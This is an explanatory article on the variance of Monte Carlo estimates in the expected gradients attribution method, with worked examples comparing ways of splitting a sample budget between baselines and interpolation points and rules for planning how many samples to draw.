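# Monte Carlo variance and sample budgets in expected gradients

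## What does expected gradients compute, and what is one sample of it?

Expected gradients is a feature attribution method. It explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each feature of the input a number, its attribution, for how much that feature contributed to the output. The features might be the pixels of a photograph or the lab results in a patient's record. People usually show pixel attributions as a picture, called an attribution map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) includes such maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, where a specialist may want to know which spots on the retina led to the grade.

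An attribution splits one prediction among the input's features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, distinguish this from an account of how the model works in general and from a causal claim about what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. In the formulas, x is the input, x_i is its i-th feature, and f(x) is a single output number, such as an image classifier's score for "goldfinch".

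### Gradients, baselines and integrated gradients

The gradient is the candidate attribution that takes the least computation. The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly with the other features fixed, and deep learning software can compute it for all features at once. The gradient fails where the model saturates, meaning that the output no longer responds to a feature that did a lot to bring it to its present level. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attribution for x is zero, even though only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

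That complaint compares two inputs, x = 2 and x = 0. The second is a baseline, a reference input x' that represents the absence of whatever the features normally convey. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that we also use a baseline when we assign blame, because we blame a cause by considering what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they use an all-black image. Full-size classifiers also saturate as the input moves from a baseline to a real photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 on blends of the two, and the score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes.

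Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IG_i(x, x') = (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average gradient is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

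That 1 equals f(2) − f(0), and this is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

Σ_i IG_i(x, x') = f(x) − f(x')

Sarpong and Commey give a short proof that the integrated gradients sum to f(x) − f(x'). Let g(α) denote the output at the interpolation point. By the chain rule, its slope g'(α) is the sum over all features of (x_i − x'_i) times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x'), on the left and the sum of the integrated gradients on the right. The model has to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of networks built from ReLUs and sigmoids.

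Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a deep network, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with a Riemann sum, which averages the gradients at m evenly spaced values of α. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, and they advise checking the total against completeness. For example, the exact attribution for f(x) = x² at x = 1, with a baseline of 0, is 1. Their sum uses the points α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1 and gives 1 + 1/m, which is 5% too high with 20 steps and 0.3% too high with 300. Repeating the calculation gives the same error because it involves no randomness.

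### From one baseline to many

Because of the factor x_i − x'_i, a feature gets zero attribution when it has the same value in the input as in the baseline, however the model uses it. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even if they make up the animal in the picture. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is all zeros, a patient's blood sugar reading of 0, which would be fatal, gets an attribution of 0.

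Giving no credit to a feature that matches the baseline makes sense if the baseline value means "absent", but it is hard to see what that value would be for blood sugar or the colour of a pixel. Replacing a black baseline with another colour only moves the blind spot to pixels of that colour. A baseline of random noise also has blind spots, wherever a noise pixel is close to the input's own value.

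Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed to average over many baselines instead, and to take them from the data. The result is expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = ∫ IG_i(x, x') p_D(x') dx'

= ∫ [ (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα ] p_D(x') dx'

Here D is the distribution of the data and p_D its density, so common kinds of input count for more than rare ones. An unknown blood sugar reading is now treated as if it could have been any of the readings in the data, in proportion to how often they occur, rather than as zero. A black pixel now gets credit through all the baselines in which it is not black. The user still has to choose D, and a different D will generally give different attributions.

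### One expectation and its estimate

If one takes the double integral literally, it is expensive. It calls for something like 20 to 300 gradients for each baseline, times as many baselines as one can afford. Erion and colleagues observed that both integrals are expected values. Averaging a function evenly over α from 0 to 1 is the same as taking its expected value when α is a uniform random number in that range, and weighting by p_D is the same as taking the expected value when x' is a random input from D. The factor x_i − x'_i does not depend on α, so it can move inside the inner integral. That leaves a single expectation over a random pair:

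EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x'_i) ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i ], with x' ~ D and α ~ U(0,1)

Call the expression in the square brackets G_i(x', α), the single-draw value for feature i. The standard way to estimate an expectation like this is the Monte Carlo method, which means taking random samples and averaging. With N independent pairs, the estimate is

(1/N) [ G_i(x'⁽¹⁾, α⁽¹⁾) + … + G_i(x'⁽ᴺ⁾, α⁽ᴺ⁾) ]

Each pair is one draw and requires one gradient evaluation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the model. The sample budget N is the number of draws.

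Unbiasedness is one of four properties that Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, ask of a Monte Carlo estimator. If somebody repeated the whole estimation many times, the results should centre on the true value. The proof takes one line. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, and each draw has the expected value EG_i(x), so

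E[estimate] = (1/N) × N × EG_i(x) = EG_i(x)

The average is unbiased for any N, including N = 1, so the only error in a single draw is noise. The draws do not need to be independent, as long as each one has the right distribution on its own.

The estimate is unbiased for expected gradients with the chosen D, which is not the same as the "real" importance of a feature, if there is such a thing. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A larger sample budget does not resolve that kind of disagreement. Taking absolute values, which is common when plotting attribution maps, also makes the estimate biased. If a pixel's true attribution is zero, its estimates scatter to both sides of zero but their absolute values average above zero, so sampling noise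 looks like slight importance.

Completeness carries over from integrated gradients, with a different total. Averaging both sides of the earlier equation over the baselines gives

Σ_i EG_i(x) = f(x) − E[f(x')]

so the attributions explain the gap between the model's output on x and its mean output over the baselines. This can matter in practice. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, look at banks that want to know why this year's loss forecast differs from last year's. They point out that expected gradients explains that particular gap only if every baseline is last year's input. With a broader set of baselines, the bank gets an explanation of some other gap.

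Mei and Lin also say that completeness holds "under exact integration", a condition that a finite number of draws does not meet. By the chain rule, the single-draw values summed over all features equal g'(α), the slope of the output at one random point on the path. That slope averages to f(x) − f(x') over the whole path, but at one point it can be far above or below that average, and it is close to zero where the model has saturated. Completeness therefore holds for the expected value of the estimate, but an actual estimate will nearly always miss the total.

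### The algorithm in SHAP and Captum

Two Python libraries implement this estimator. In SHAP it is the class GradientExplainer, and in Captum, which works with PyTorch models, it is GradientShap. The user supplies a background set, a collection of inputs that usually comes from the training data. For every draw, the software then does the following:

1. It picks a random row of the background set as the baseline x'.
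2. If the user has asked for smoothing, it adds Gaussian noise to the input x. Both libraries leave this off by default.
3. It picks one random α between 0 and 1 and computes the interpolation point αx + (1 − α)x'.
4. It computes the gradient of the chosen output at that point.
5. It multiplies the gradient, feature by feature, by x − x'.

At the end it averages the products over all draws, of which there are 200 by default in SHAP and 5 in Captum.

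Since the baselines come from the background set, D is in effect that set and not the whole population behind it. If the user supplies 100 rows, a million draws will get very close to the average over those rows, but not necessarily to the population average. The optional noise comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and which SHAP's own description of expected gradients lists among the method's ingredients. Adding this noise changes the quantity being estimated and doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The software uses the noisy input both in the interpolation point and in the difference x − x', so the attributions add up, in expectation, to the mean output over noisy copies of x minus the mean output over baselines. Turning off Captum's multiply_by_inputs switch skips the fifth step, so the result is an average gradient and completeness no longer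 applies.

The definition requires all features to share the same α in each draw. If every feature had its own α, the interpolation point could land anywhere in the box between x' and x instead of on the straight line, and completeness would fail. For example, let f = x₁²x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), so the output rises by 1. On the straight line the two attributions are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1. With a separate α for each feature they are 1/2 and 1/3 on average, which add up to only 5/6.

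One draw also gives a value for every feature, because a backward pass returns the partial derivatives for the whole input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one gradient evaluation yields 150,528 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Mei and Lin note that the amount of computation therefore grows with the number of draws, whereas exact Shapley values, an older way of dividing credit from game theory, can take up to 2ᵏ model runs for k features.

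Because the features share the same draws, their errors are not independent. All the pixels in a draw use the same baseline image x', which enters the result through the factor x − x'. With few draws, the noise in an attribution map can look less like random speckle and more like faint shapes from the baselines, which a viewer might mistake for something that affects the model's output. SHAP lets the user fix the random seed so that a second run gives the same map. This makes the error repeatable but no smaller, so identical maps from the same seed are not evidence of accuracy.

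### Three draws by hand

We can work through an example by hand with f(x) = x². The input is x = 1, as before, but the baseline x' is now uniform on [0, 1]. Because there is only one feature, completeness implies that the integrated gradients value for each baseline is f(1) − f(x') = 1 − x'². The average of x'² over [0, 1] is 1/3, so the exact expected gradients attribution is 2/3, or about 0.667.

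The gradient of f at any point is twice that point, so the single-draw value is

G(x', α) = (1 − x') × 2(x' + α(1 − x'))

This can be as low as 0, for instance when the baseline coincides with the input, and as high as 2, when the baseline is 0 and α is 1. Here are three possible draws:

| Baseline x' | α | Interpolation point | Gradient | x − x' | Single-draw value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.9 | 1.638 |
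| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.2 | 0.352 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.616 |

The first value is about two and a half times the right answer, the second is roughly half of it, and the third is fairly close. Their average is 0.869, which is 30% too high. The estimate also doesn't match the average change in output from the three sampled baselines. The mean of f over those baselines is 0.247, so the average change is 0.753.

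The first two draws have almost the same gradient, but their values differ by a factor of nearly five because one baseline is far from the input and the other is close. The baselines in the first and third draws give similar exact integrated gradients values, 0.99 and 0.91. Their single-sample values, 1.638 and 0.616, differ mainly because the first α fell near the steep end of its path and the third near the shallow end.

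## Why pair each baseline with a single random interpolation point?

The three draws worked out by hand differed in both their baselines and their values of α. A larger sample budget averages out both kinds of variation, but it can be divided between baselines and interpolation points in different ways. With 200 gradient evaluations, someone who already has code for integrated gradients might average over 10 baselines with 20 interpolation points on each path. The algorithm in SHAP and Captum would instead use 200 baselines with one random point each.

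Expected gradients needs only the average of the path integrals, so one point per path is enough. A single point approximates its own path's integral very poorly, but the errors tend to cancel across paths. In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) give the general rule for an average nested inside another calculation. If the outer calculation is linear in the inner average, as it is when the outer calculation is also an average, the two combine into a single expectation and one inner draw per outer draw is enough. Both ways of dividing the 200 evaluations are therefore unbiased, and only their variances differ.

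Erion and colleagues said they collapsed the two integrals because integrating over several baselines is "expensive in terms of time and memory", and they wanted attributions for every training example in every pass through the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes a small practical advantage too. Approximating the second integral with its own sum adds a setting, the number of baselines, whereas with one point per baseline the user only has to choose N. Neither reason shows which design is more accurate for the same amount of computation, so we need the variance to compare them.

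### The variance of an n × m design

Suppose we use n baselines with m random points each, so that N = nm. For a single baseline x', the m single-draw values have the average

A = (1/m) [ G(x', α₁) + … + G(x', α_m) ]

The law of total variance splits the variance of A into the variance of its mean given the baseline and the average of its variance given the baseline. Mohamed and colleagues use the same law to compare Monte Carlo estimators.

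Given the baseline, the mean of A is the exact integrated gradients value, whatever m is. Call the variance of that value from one baseline to another B, the between-baseline variance. With the baseline held fixed, the m values are independent, so averaging them divides their variance by m. Call the variance of one such value, averaged over baselines, W, the within-path variance. Then

Var(A) = B + W/m

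The final estimate averages n independent copies of A, so

Var(estimate) = B/n + W/(nm)

Survey statisticians know this formula well. It appears in *Two-stage cluster random sampling*, a textbook chapter on surveys that first pick areas at random and then points within each area. The areas correspond to baselines and the points to values of α.

For a fixed budget we can replace n by N/m, which gives

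Var(estimate) = (mB + W)/N

W contributes W/N to the variance however we split the budget, but B contributes mB/N, which grows with m. One point per baseline (m = 1) therefore gives the smallest variance whenever B is above zero.

Two points on the same path share a baseline, so if that baseline is unusual, both values are off in the same direction and averaging them doesn't cancel the error. A point on a new path takes one gradient evaluation, just as a second point on the same path would, but it samples a new baseline as well as a new α.

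B and W differ from feature to feature, since a pixel in the corner of an animal photograph may hardly matter while one on the animal's face matters a lot. But the argument holds for each feature separately, so choosing m = 1 doesn't trade accuracy on one pixel for accuracy on another.

### 200 × 1 against 10 × 20

In the running example, f(x) = x² at x = 1 with baselines uniform on [0, 1], we can calculate both variances exactly. The integrated gradients value for a baseline is 1 − x'², which has the same variance as x'²:

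B = E[x'⁴] − (E[x'²])² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

For W, write the single-draw value as

G(x', α) = 2x'(1 − x') + 2α(1 − x')²

With x' fixed, only α is random, and a uniform α has variance 1/12. The variance along that path is 4(1 − x')⁴/12, or (1 − x')⁴/3. The average of (1 − x')⁴ over the baselines is 1/5, so

W = 1/15 = 3/45 ≈ 0.067

A single draw has variance B + W = 7/45, or about 0.156. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. With 200 baselines and one point each, it is

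√(0.0889/200 + 0.0667/200) = √0.00078 ≈ 0.028

and with 10 baselines and 20 points each, it is

√(0.0889/10 + 0.0667/200) = √0.00922 ≈ 0.096

The correct value is 0.667, so the typical error is about 4% in one case and 14% in the other. The table adds some designs in between. Its last column shows how many single draws, each with its own baseline, would be equally precise.

| Baselines n | Points per baseline m | B/n | W/(nm) | Standard error | Equivalent single draws |
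|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.00044 | 0.00033 | 0.028 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.00089 | 0.00033 | 0.035 | 127 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.00222 | 0.00033 | 0.051 | 61 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.00444 | 0.00033 | 0.069 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00889 | 0.00033 | 0.096 | 17 |

Using 200 gradient evaluations on 10 baselines gives no more precision than 17 single draws would. More points on the same 10 paths would hardly help. Even exact values for all 10 path integrals would only reduce the standard error from 0.096 to 0.094.

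Mohamed and colleagues discuss this kind of exact inner calculation as a way to reduce variance. It never increases the variance of an outer draw, but they warn that if it takes a lot of computation, taking more ordinary draws may work at least as well. Here, an exact path integral lowers the variance of one baseline's contribution from 7/45 to 4/45, and averaging 1.75 single draws would do the same. An exact integral is therefore worth at most 1.75 gradient evaluations, far fewer than the 20 to 300 steps people usually use for one.

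The 10 × 20 design can also look more precise than it is. Treating the 200 values as independent and dividing their standard deviation by √200 typically gives a standard error of about 0.027, less than a third of the true figure. The correct calculation, given in *Two-stage cluster random sampling*, divides the sample variance of the ten baseline averages by n, the number of baselines, to get the squared standard error. The number of points per baseline does not appear in the formula because its effect is already in the spread of the averages.

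Some published work does use several points per path. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, average the gradients of an image classifier, ResNet-34, near an input. They use 100 reference images and 5 random points towards each, for a total of 500 points. Their average omits the factor x − x' and stays within a ball around the input, so it isn't quite expected gradients, but the same decomposition applies. Its precision must lie between that of 100 and that of 500 independent draws. If B and W had the same ratio as in the running example, it would be as precise as 152 independent draws.

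### How much it matters

The loss from a larger m depends on the ratio of W to B, and we can't infer that ratio for a deep network from a quadratic in one variable. Two extreme cases give some idea of the range.

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so every point on a path gives the same value and W is zero. Using 20 points for each of 10 baselines is then exactly as good as using one point for each.

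At the other extreme are models that saturate early, as Inception V4 does. Suppose, as a simplification, that the output makes its whole change Δ at a steady rate in the first tenth of every path and is flat after that. The sum of the single-draw values over all features equals the slope of the output at the random point. That sum is 10Δ one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its mean is Δ and its variance is 9Δ². If the standard deviation of Δ between baselines is a third of its mean, W is 90 times B. The standard error is then 22% of the mean change for 200 × 1 and 25% for 10 × 20.

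So for a strongly saturating model, the choice of m may not matter much. The 200 × 1 design is still better, but most of the noise comes from where the interpolation point falls on the path, and both designs sample 200 positions.

### When a new baseline is expensive

Surveyors often take several points per area, even though they know it is statistically wasteful, because once they have travelled to an area, another sample there takes little extra work. *Two-stage cluster random sampling* gives an example on soil organic matter in Voorst, an area divided into 24 half-kilometre squares. Over 10,000 simulations of each survey, the variance was 179.6 for four squares with ten points each and 56.3 for 40 points spread at random over the whole area. Clustering the points roughly triples the variance, even though these two figures imply that W is about three times B.

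To include this in the comparison, let each new baseline cost c_b and each gradient evaluation c_g. The total cost is C = n(c_b + m·c_g). If we solve for n and put it into the variance formula, we get

Var(estimate) = (B + W/m)(c_b + m·c_g)/C

= [ B·c_b + W·c_g + m·B·c_g + W·c_b/m ]/C

Only m·B·c_g and W·c_b/m depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

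m = √( (c_b/c_g) × (W/B) )

This is the classical result for two-stage sampling, and the textbook chapter gives it in the same form. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a university lecture, gives a version for groups of limited size and recommends taking one element per group when the formula gives less than 1. In its worked examples, a new group costs ten times as much as a new element. The best number of elements per group is then about 1.8 when W is a third of B, and about 17 when W is 30 times B.

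For expected gradients, c_b is normally close to zero, because the background set is already in memory and picking another row takes almost no time compared with a forward and backward pass through a network. The formula then gives a value near zero, so m = 1. In the running example, two points per baseline would be better than one only if drawing a new baseline took more than 8/3 times as long as a gradient evaluation. It would have to take about 530 times as long for 20 points per baseline to be optimal.

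Baselines could be slow to obtain if somebody had to load large scans over a slow connection, or produce each baseline with a simulator or a generative model. Suppose obtaining a baseline takes as long as 12 gradient evaluations. With the running example's variances, the best number of points per baseline is m = √(12 × 3/4) = 3. In the time of 600 gradient evaluations, one could use 40 baselines with three points each, for a standard error of 0.053, or 46 baselines with one point each, for a slightly higher standard error of 0.058.

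In the saturating example, where W is 90 times B, three points per baseline are optimal even if a baseline takes only a tenth as much compute as a gradient evaluation. But the standard error is only 2% lower than with one point, so a second setting is hardly worth adding.

It would also help if points on the same path could share some of the computation. *Improving Efficiency*, part of a textbook on rendering, describes a well-known case of this in computer graphics, called "splitting". To find the colour of a pixel, the program traces a ray from the camera into the scene and then samples the light arriving where the ray lands. Several light samples can use the same camera ray, so the program traces that ray only once. Ordinary expected gradients has no counterpart to the camera ray, because moving to another α usually changes all the features in which the baseline and the input differ, and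 the network has to process the new point from the beginning.

One-off overhead, such as the time it takes to start the software, does not affect the best m. It is the same for 200 baselines with one point each as for 10 baselines with 20 points each.

### Other reasons to take more points per path

If the background set has only 50 rows and the budget is 200, one could use every row four times instead of picking rows at random. This would eliminate the between-baseline sampling error relative to the average over those 50 rows, leaving only W/200. The lecture on optimum sample sizes includes a factor for this, 1 − n/N, where n is the number of groups sampled and N is the total number of groups. It reduces the between-group term to zero when the sample includes every group.

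Another exception is when someone wants more than the average, such as an estimate of B, which measures how much an explanation depends on the baseline. With one point per baseline, the variance of the values estimates B + W, which is 7/45 in the running example, while B is only 4/45. Using more baselines does not correct this overestimate. With 20 random points per baseline, the variance of the per-baseline averages estimates B + W/20, which is still 4% too high.

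The rule about linear calculations does not cover squaring. Rainforth and colleagues show that when the outer calculation is non-linear, the number of inner draws generally has to grow along with the number of outer draws. For smooth functions, they recommend letting n grow as the square of m. They also show that one can handle products by drawing a separate sample for each factor. This works for B because the square of an integral is the product of two copies of it, so two independent points on each path are enough. The covariance between the two values across baselines is B. A short pilot run with m = 2 would therefore be enough to estimate B and W before choosing a design, although m = 1 will be the best choice in most applications anyway.

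In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a variant of expected gradients that needs more points per baseline for a different reason. Features move along the path according to a causal graph instead of independently, so a gene that regulates another gene used by the model can get credit for its indirect effect. They write that standard expected gradients performs well with one point per baseline because feature i moves along a straight path at the constant rate x_i − x'_i, which a single draw gives exactly. In their method, part of this rate has no simple formula, so they approximate it from the difference between neighbouring points on the path, and the approximation is poor if the points are far apart. They therefore recommend using more of a fixed sample budget for points per baseline and less for additional baselines.

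The explanation given for the standard method is correct, but it covers only the factor x_i − x'_i. The model's gradient still varies along the path, so a single draw does not estimate the integral accurately. One point per baseline works well because the noise averages out over many baselines.

### With one baseline, use a grid

If there is only one baseline, B is zero and the argument for m = 1 no longer applies. As Mei and Lin point out, expected gradients is then a randomised way of calculating integrated gradients. All N points lie on the same path, and the only remaining choice is where to place them along it.

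Random positions are a poor choice because some will bunch together and leave gaps elsewhere. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a fixed baseline of 0, a single draw at position α gives 2α, so the average of 20 random draws has a standard error of √(1/60), or about 0.13. An evenly spaced sum with 20 steps has an error of 0.05, and moving each point to the middle of its interval reduces the error to zero.

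Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, got stable results with just 2 or 3 interpolation points per path. They explain why an optimiser recommends new settings for an ore-crushing machine, and each explanation compares an earlier operating point with a new one. Over 72 such pairs, the attributions for nearly all single-number inputs had a correlation above 0.99 with those from KernelSHAP, a slower method run with 1,000 samples. The gradient probably changes little between the two operating points, because the recommendation is a smooth function of the inputs and, in the scenario they report, the points are close together. So few interpolation points are unlikely to be enough for an image classifier with a black baseline.

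A grid can also replace random sampling when there are many baselines, if they all lie on one line. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) sample baselines from the straight path between an original baseline and the input. They prove that the resulting average equals a single weighted path integral. An evenly spaced sum can estimate this integral, and on smooth models its error falls faster than that of random sampling. Baselines from a training set generally lie in many different directions from the input, so ordinary expected gradients can't be simplified this way.

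### Why not always use the midpoint?

If we are going to use one point per path, it is tempting to put it in the middle every time. In the running example this works perfectly. With α = 1/2 the single-draw value is

(1 − x') × 2 × (1 + x')/2 = 1 − x'²

which is the exact integrated gradients value for that baseline. W disappears, and the standard error with 200 draws falls from 0.028 to 0.021. It looks like the exact path integral from before, at the price of one gradient evaluation.

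The midpoint gives the right answer in this example because the function is quadratic. The gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so its average equals its value halfway. This is true of quadratic functions with any number of features, but not of functions in general. Other fixed positions give the wrong answer even for the quadratic. If α is always 0, the expected result is 1/3, and if it is always 1, the expected result is 1, while the right answer is 2/3.

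For a case where the midpoint fails too, take f(x) = x³, again at x = 1 with baselines uniform on [0, 1]. The exact expected gradients attribution is 1 − E[x'³] = 3/4. With α fixed at 1/2, the expected result is

E[ (1 − x') × 3 × ((1 + x')/2)² ] = 11/16 = 0.6875

which is about 8% too low. This is a bias, and additional baselines only bring the estimate closer to 0.6875.

The midpoint may still be the better choice for a small budget, because it is less noisy. For the cubic with N draws, the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) is 0.295/N with a random α and 0.058/N + 0.0039 with the midpoint. The midpoint therefore has the lower error up to 60 draws, and a random α does better beyond that. With 200 draws, the root-mean-square error is 0.038 for a random α and 0.065 for the midpoint.

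The bias can be much worse in a saturating network. In the example where the output changes only in the first tenth of the path, the slope at the midpoint is zero for every baseline. The attributions in each draw would then add up to zero, however much the output differs between the baseline and the input. A fixed point near the start, at α = 0.05, would instead make the total ten times too large, because the slope there is 10Δ.

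Any fixed position that gives the right total would depend on the model and the input, and usually on the baseline and the feature as well. Drawing α uniformly at random avoids having to find one. In the saturating example, the resulting estimate is zero 90% of the time and ten times the right total the other 10%, which is very noisy but correct on average.

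## How fast does the error fall, and how many samples are enough?

Averaging more draws brings the estimate closer to the exact attribution. Mohamed and colleagues call this property consistency and note that it usually follows from the law of large numbers. That law guarantees convergence but doesn't give the rate, which comes from the variance.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single-draw value for some feature. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of N draws has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

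Var(estimate) = σ²/N, and standard error = σ/√N

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. In the running example σ² is 7/45, so σ is about 0.394. The standard error is 0.028 with 200 draws, 0.014 with 800 and 0.0028 with 20,000.

The number of features does not appear in the formula. This is the main advantage of random sampling here, because evenly spaced grids become impractical in many dimensions, as Mohamed and colleagues point out. A grid with ten values for each of 60 features would have 10⁶⁰ points. With 200 random draws, the standard error is σ/√200 whether the baseline has one feature or 150,528. The model, the input and the baselines affect the standard error only through σ.

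### Planning a budget from a pilot run

The average of many independent draws has a roughly normal distribution, and a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Suppose we want 95% of estimates to fall within ε of the exact attribution. Setting 1.96σ/√N equal to ε and solving for N gives the planning rule

N = (1.96 s/ε)²

where s is an estimate of σ from a small pilot run. The margin ε is in the units of the model's output, and the user has to decide how much error matters. For the running example, a margin of 0.02 is 3% of the attribution, and the rule gives

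N = (1.96 × 0.394/0.02)² ≈ 1,500

A margin of 0.05 would need only about 240 draws.

Here we know σ exactly, but for a real model we have to estimate it from the pilot. The three draws we worked out by hand earlier have a standard deviation of 0.68, which would lead to a budget of 4,400 draws, three times as many as we need. With 50 pilot draws, the planned budget would typically be between about 1,200 and 1,800. The pilot draws also count towards the final average, so a larger pilot doesn't waste any draws.

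SHAP's return_variances option seems suited to planning a sample budget, but its documentation does not define the variance it returns. Users should first check whether it is the variance of a single draw or of the average, since confusing the two would make the budget badly wrong.

A pilot can also go wrong by missing rare large values. In the saturating example of the previous section, the output changes only in the first tenth of each path. A pilot of 20 draws has a 12% chance of missing that stretch entirely. Each draw's values would then sum to zero across the features, so s for that total would be zero and the rule would give a sample size of zero. If the change happened in the first hundredth of the path, even 50 draws would miss it 61% of the time.

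The rule applies to one feature at a time, and s differs between features, so for a whole attribution map a cautious user would take the largest s among the features that matter. Even then, about 5% of the values can miss the margin, or some 7,500 values for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Few people looking at the map as a picture need all 150,528 values to be within the margin at once. Requiring that with 95% probability raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 5.1 and the budget by a factor of nearly seven.

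### Bounds that hold for any N

The planning rule relies on a normal approximation and on an estimate of σ. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither. If every single-draw value lies between a and b, then

P(|estimate − exact| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/(b − a)²)

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

N = (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

In the running example the values lie between 0 and 2. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 18,400 draws, twelve times as many as the pilot rule.

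That factor of twelve has two sources. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so its bound must hold for the noisiest distribution on that range, which puts half of the values at each end. That distribution has a variance of 1, while the actual variance is 0.156, and this difference multiplies the budget by 6.4. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from using an inequality that holds for every distribution instead of the normal approximation.

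Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range, and so avoids most of the first loss. If no value is further than M from the mean,

P(|estimate − exact| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Nε²/(2σ² + 2Mε/3))

With M = 4/3, the same margin and probability need about 3,030 draws, roughly twice the pilot figure.

For a deep network, the range is hard to find. A guaranteed range requires a limit on how large the gradient could be anywhere between the input and any baseline. One can derive such a limit from the network's weights, but it tends to be far larger than any gradient that occurs, and Hoeffding's sample budget grows with the square of the limit. Taking the range from the pilot samples instead loses the guarantee, because they may not include the extreme values. The pilot estimate is therefore normally the better planning tool, although it assumes that the pilot samples are representative.

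### What makes a single draw noisy

A linear model shows the effect of the baselines alone. Its gradient for feature i is a fixed weight w_i, so the single-draw value is

G_i = w_i(x_i − x'_i)

As α adds no variance here, all the noise comes from the baseline's value of that feature, and the standard error is

|w_i| × sd(x'_i)/√N

where sd(x'_i) is the feature's standard deviation over the baselines. If the feature has unit variance and N is 200, this is 1/√200 of |w_i|, or about 7%.

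Whether 7% of the weight is a large error depends on the input. The exact attribution is w_i times the distance between x_i and the average baseline value. If the input is two standard deviations above average, the standard error is 3.5% of the attribution. If it is only a tenth of a standard deviation above average, the standard error is 71% of the attribution, even though the absolute error is the same. (Nobody needs to sample for a linear model, of course. One gradient evaluation with the average baseline gives the exact answer.)

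In a non-linear model, a background set that mixes very different kinds of input, such as patients from intensive care and from routine check-ups, will usually produce noisier draws than a narrow one. But narrowing the set just to reduce the noise would be a mistake, because it changes what the attribution measures.

Steep gradients on a short stretch of the path can add much more noise. In the saturating example, if the steep stretch takes up a fraction p of the path and the total change Δ is the same for every baseline, the sum of a draw's values over all features has a standard deviation of

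Δ√(1/p − 1)

For p = 0.1 this is 3Δ, and for p = 0.01 it is about 10Δ. By the planning rule, getting the total to within 10% takes about 3,500 draws in the first case and 38,000 in the second. A classifier that is confident over most of the path therefore takes more draws to explain to the same precision than one whose score rises gradually.

The third cause is cancellation. Suppose raising a feature increases the output at a rate of 10 on the first half of the path and decreases it at a rate of 9 on the second half, and the feature changes by 1. The exact attribution is 0.5, but each draw gives either 10 or −9, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Estimating this attribution to within 10% would take about 139,000 draws. Cancellation can also happen between baselines, when a feature pushes the output up relative to some and down relative to others.

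It makes sense to set one absolute error margin for the whole map, such as 5% of the largest attribution, rather than a percentage of each attribution. A percentage margin can require 139,000 gradient evaluations for a feature whose net contribution is small. Even with an absolute margin, a feature with heavy cancellation will need more draws than you would expect from its small attribution.

### Getting the order of two features right

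People often use attributions as a ranking, for instance to list the three main reasons for refusing a loan. Two features can both have small errors and still come out in the wrong order if their attributions are close. What matters for the order is the variance of the difference between their single-draw values:

Var(G_i − G_j) = Var(G_i) + Var(G_j) − 2 Cov(G_i, G_j)

The covariance is generally not zero, because the features' values are estimated from the same draws. If an unusual baseline raises both values, much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other.

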